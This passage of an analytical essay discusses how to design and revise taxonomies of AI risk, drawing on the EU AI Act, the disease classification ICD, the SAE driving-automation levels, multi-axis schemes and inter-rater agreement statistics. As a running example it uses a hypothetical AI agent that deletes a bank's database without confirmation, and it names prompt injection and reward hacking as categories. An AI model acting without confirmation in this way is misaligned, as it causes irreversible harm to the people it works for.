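Broad wording also doesn't help a scheme that classifies the wrong thing. The 2021 draft of the Act defined AI broadly enough to cover many techniques, but it assumed that each system had a purpose. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, argues that no interpretation of the draft could make it fit general-purpose models. In his view, legislators could redesign the draft only because they had not yet adopted it when ChatGPT came out.

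This may be slightly too pessimistic, since the EU took less than eight months to propose and adopt its 2026 amendment. But that amendment mostly moved dates and left the eight high-risk areas alone, so it is weak evidence that legislators could have redesigned the tiers as quickly. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, sees a related problem in the roles the Act gives to companies. It argues that AI supply chains are already more complex than the Act provides for, and that some provisions could lock in particular technologies and business arrangements.

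### Why institutions keep old categories

Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, race. In theory, a classification follows consistent principles, covers everything and puts each thing in only one category, but Bowker and Star argued that no classification in real use meets all these conditions. People keep imperfect categories because they have built forms, software, training and payments around them, and changing a category means changing all of those too.

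One of their main cases is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record causes of illness and death. It began as a list of causes of death in 1893, and governments planned to revise it about every ten years. They kept roughly to this schedule until the ninth revision in 1975. The World Health Organization (WHO) then endorsed the tenth in 1990 and the eleventh in 2019. American hospitals and insurers didn't switch to the tenth revision for billing until October 2015, after doctors' groups had lobbied against the cost.

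The ICD also has *residual categories*, such as "other specified" and "unspecified", for cases that don't fit elsewhere. These let a doctor record an unusual illness without forcing it into the wrong group, but a new disease can go unnoticed in them. The United States had no separate cause-of-death category for HIV until 1987, several years into the epidemic. By 2020 the WHO had codes in reserve for new diseases and could assign one to COVID-19 within weeks.

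Most of the AI schemes don't have an "other" category, so people put odd cases, such as a hypothetical bank's deleted database, in the broadest category available. Someone reading the totals would then miss a new kind of failure. An "other" category would be more useful, provided somebody regularly read the cases in it.

### The levels of driving automation

The engineering association SAE International has published its levels of driving automation since 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six:

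- **Level 0:** a person does all the driving.
- **Level 1:** the system helps with either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** it handles both, but the driver must keep watching the road.
- **Level 3:** it does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over.
- **Level 4:** it also deals with its own failures in those conditions.
- **Level 5:** it can drive wherever and whenever a human driver reasonably could.

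The levels of driving automation depend on how the person and the system divide the work, so a manufacturer can replace radar with cameras without changing a car's level. They also apply to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so the same car might have a Level 3 feature for motorways and a Level 4 feature for parking. Classifying each feature separately would suit AI agents too, since an agent allowed to pay small bills on its own might need approval for large ones.

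SAE revised J3016, its driving automation standard, in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2021 revision kept the six levels but clarified the boundaries between them, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). One difficult question was how to classify a driverless car that gets help from a control room. Suppose a badly parked van blocks the lane. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), committee chair Barbara Wendling explains that the car is at Level 3 if a remote operator steers it past the van, and at Level 4 if the operator only sends instructions and the car does the driving.

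Some suppliers have still tried to blur the boundaries by advertising "Level 2-Plus", which doesn't exist. "There are no in-betweens!" Wendling says, because the person in the driver's seat either has to watch the road or doesn't. A strict boundary helps governments that want to attach duties to it. But it also lets a manufacturer improve a Level 2 system for years without changing its level, as long as the driver still has to watch.

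A system's level also depends on what its designers expect people to do, which may differ from what people actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver. The five autonomy levels for AI agents have the same weakness, because an agent's level stays the same even if an employee approves every request without reading it.

SAE International calls the standard descriptive and sets no safety requirements in it. Wendling compares it to a constitution, with other standards supplying the detail. This has probably helped the levels last, but it also means that a car's level doesn't show how safely it drives.

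### Harm or technique

People who want durable AI categories often suggest defining them by harm instead of technique, and there is good evidence for this. "Privacy" stayed on risk lists while AI changed from scoring loans to writing text. Neither data protection law nor the EU's ban on "nudifier" apps depends on which technique a system uses.

But a harm often has several possible causes, and each needs a different remedy. Someone who knows only that the bank lost data can't tell whether to restrict the agent's permissions, correct its instructions or defend it against malicious emails. Developers also have to test a model before it has harmed anyone. Some categories that describe how a failure happens, such as reward hacking and adversarial attacks, have also lasted well.

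The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) groups many infections by the organism that causes them and many other diseases by the part of the body they affect. AI schemes should probably also classify by both cause and effect, using harms to decide who has a legal duty and causes to decide what to fix. They should avoid naming techniques tied to one generation of products. A category such as "hidden instructions in material that a system reads" should last longer than "malicious browser plugins".

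### Separate axes for source, failure and harm

A scheme can include both causes and harms by recording them separately. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of risk. One incident can belong in both categories, because prompt injection is the source of a problem and unauthorised access is what the agent does as a result.

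*AgentDoG* instead asks where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted, much like the scheme from Khoo and colleagues. It has eight sources, eleven types of failure and ten types of harm. Its 29 labels can therefore describe this many combinations:

8 × 11 × 10 = 880

A classification is easier to update if it lists sources, failures and harms separately, although many combinations of the three will never occur. If attackers find a new way to reach an agent, the publisher adds one source and can combine it with all the existing failures and harms. In a single list, the publisher might need a new entry for every combination worth distinguishing.

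Separate axes don't remove all the overlaps, however. The bank's deleted database could get different labels on every axis:

| Axis | One reasonable label | Another reasonable label |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The agent's own faulty reasoning | Misleading information, because the two databases looked alike |
| Failure | Acting without confirmation | Poor planning |
| Harm | Financial loss | Damage to the bank's systems |

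Two careful auditors could describe this incident in eight ways. The employee's vague instruction to tidy the records may also have contributed, but both detailed entries for user input are about malicious instructions. Vague but honest requests are common, so this is a serious gap.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses seven axes. They record whether a risk:

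- is intentional
- comes from what a model can do or from its failure
- starts with people, AI or both
- involves one agent or several
- follows a simple chain of events or a more complex one
- affects mainly those involved or outsiders too
- is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

Chin links possible safeguards to the answers. For example, for any risk that involves several agents, he suggests mapping how they interact. A company could use that advice for a risk nobody has named yet, which is an advantage over a fixed list.

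A risk's place on an axis can be hard to defend. Chin classes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "internalized", which he defines as mostly affecting people directly involved in the activity, but the victims of a biological attack usually have nothing to do with making the weapon. He acknowledges some subjectivity in a different part of his method, separating hazards from other sources of risk. Each extra axis makes the description more detailed but gives people something else to disagree about.

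### How often people agree

Researchers can measure this disagreement by asking several people to label the same cases independently. The raw percentage of matching labels can be misleading, so they often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

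An AI incident database in which most reports fall under one heading could have high raw agreement between auditors even if its labels were almost useless. Suppose two auditors sort 100 incidents into attacks and accidents and agree on 82. If each calls half of the incidents accidents, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.64. If each calls 90 of them accidents, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is zero.

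*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures in teams of AI agents into 14 types, such as ignoring another agent's messages or stopping before the task is finished. Three experts who labelled the same records reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88, which is very high and one of the best results for AI failures. But the researchers had revised the definitions over several rounds until the experts agreed, so people who had only the published definitions would probably agree less.

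People tend to agree less about whether content is harmful. For *WildGuard* (2024), Han, Rao and colleagues had three people label each prompt and answer in a test set. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two people, was about 0.5 for whether an answer was harmful and about 0.7 for whether the model had refused the request. A refusal is usually obvious from the text, but people have to judge harm for themselves.

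These two studies cover failures in records and harmful text, which are easier to label than most risks in the broad taxonomies. Reviewers' agreement can't be measured for the MIT repository, because only one reviewer coded each risk.

Low agreement doesn't always stop institutions from using a category. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual in 2013, it had pairs of clinicians interview the same patients separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. The association kept depression in the manual, but doctors and researchers could at least see how unreliable the diagnosis was. Publishers of AI risk schemes could cheaply run the same kind of trial on a few hundred incidents.

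### A test for every category

A test can make a vague category much more precise. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use tests to decide how broad a category should be. They split a risk if checking it takes two different methods, and merge two risks if auditors would always test them together.

They also set different thresholds for different kinds of privacy leak. A model gets the worst severity score if it reveals personal data from earlier in a conversation in at least 60% of trials. For data memorised in training, the threshold is 30%, because the user may not know the data are there. A leak rate of 51% would therefore get the worst score for memorised data, and would still be serious for data from the conversation.

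The main argument against requiring tests is that some important risks, such as concentration of power, have no good test. If a publisher deleted every category without a test, the list would be skewed towards risks that are easy to measure. Tests can also distort a category, as happened with medical advice when MLCommons relied on disclaimers. Tests often become outdated before the categories they measure, because models improve until the questions are too easy.

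A good compromise is to keep a category that has no test and mark it as untested. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, for example, list data leaks between customers as a possible failure in their taxonomy, though they have not yet written a test for them. For such leaks, "not tested" would be a far more useful entry in a bank's annual report than "no issues found".

### Planning for revision

Publishers can make revisions less disruptive by giving each category a permanent identifier and each edition a version number. Galdon Clavell and colleagues ran their privacy test under version 2.0.0, when the category was called "PII (personally identifiable information) leakage". Version 3.0.0 broadened the category and renamed it "sensitive information leakage". The old identifier leads to the new entry, and the test result records which version was used, so readers can tell that the test covered the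 narrower category.

Eticas marks new categories as "emerging" until their definitions are stable. Agentic AI entered the taxonomy this way and became an established category in the next version. The label lets a publisher add a category early without presenting it as ready for use. But Eticas doesn't publish its emerging entries, which make up 38 of its 70 subcategories, so outsiders can't criticise them or use them as a warning.

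Schrepel examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 and found that nearly all set dates for review, usually every three to five years. The AI Act is unusual in also requiring yearly reviews. But he found that only the Digital Services Act gives regulators something close to continuous data from companies, so reviews of the other seven laws may have to rely on old information.

A review date guarantees only that someone looks at the list. A second trigger based on evidence would help, such as more than 10% of new incidents being classified as "other". Reviewers could then follow Bennett Moses's suggestion to list everything that a technology newly makes possible, then check which rules apply to each item and whether they should. For AI agents, the list would include deleting records, making payments and recruiting other agents. A reviewer who started with "deleting records" would quickly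 find the gap in the AI Act's tiers.

The strongest reason not to revise often is that people lose the ability to compare one year with another. When the United States began using the ICD's tenth revision for death statistics in 1999, deaths from influenza and pneumonia appeared to fall by about 30% and deaths from Alzheimer's disease to rise by about 55%, purely because of the new coding rules. Statisticians knew this because they had coded the same deaths from 1996 under both revisions. They could then calculate a comparability ratio for each cause:

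C = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

When the United States began classifying causes of death under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) in 1999, statisticians coded deaths from 1996 under both ICD-9 and ICD-10. ICD-10 attributed about 0.70 times as many deaths to influenza and pneumonia as ICD-9 did, and about 1.55 times as many to Alzheimer's disease. Researchers could use these ratios to adjust for the break and keep using the older data. An AI incident database could do the same by labelling one year's reports under both its old and new categories. Labelling reports twice would take some work, but keeping an outdated category also makes comparisons misleading if its meaning has changed, as the meaning of "privacy" has.

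Legal certainty is harder to protect. Schrepel supports adaptable laws but warns that rules a government can change at will allow arbitrary enforcement. Companies also need time to prepare. When the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems at the last minute in 2026, a careful company might already have spent heavily to meet the original deadline.

Longer notice and fixed review dates would reduce this problem. Legislators could also let companies follow the version of a rule that was in force when they launched a product. But that would leave the public with weaker protection for as long as the old product stayed on sale, as the AI Act's exemption for existing high-risk systems does.

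It makes sense to revise different parts of a classification at different speeds. Examples and tests can change several times a year, because mistakes in them are easy to correct. Categories can change about once a year, with the old and new labels both in use for a while. Legal duties should change less often and with plenty of notice, unless people are already being hurt.
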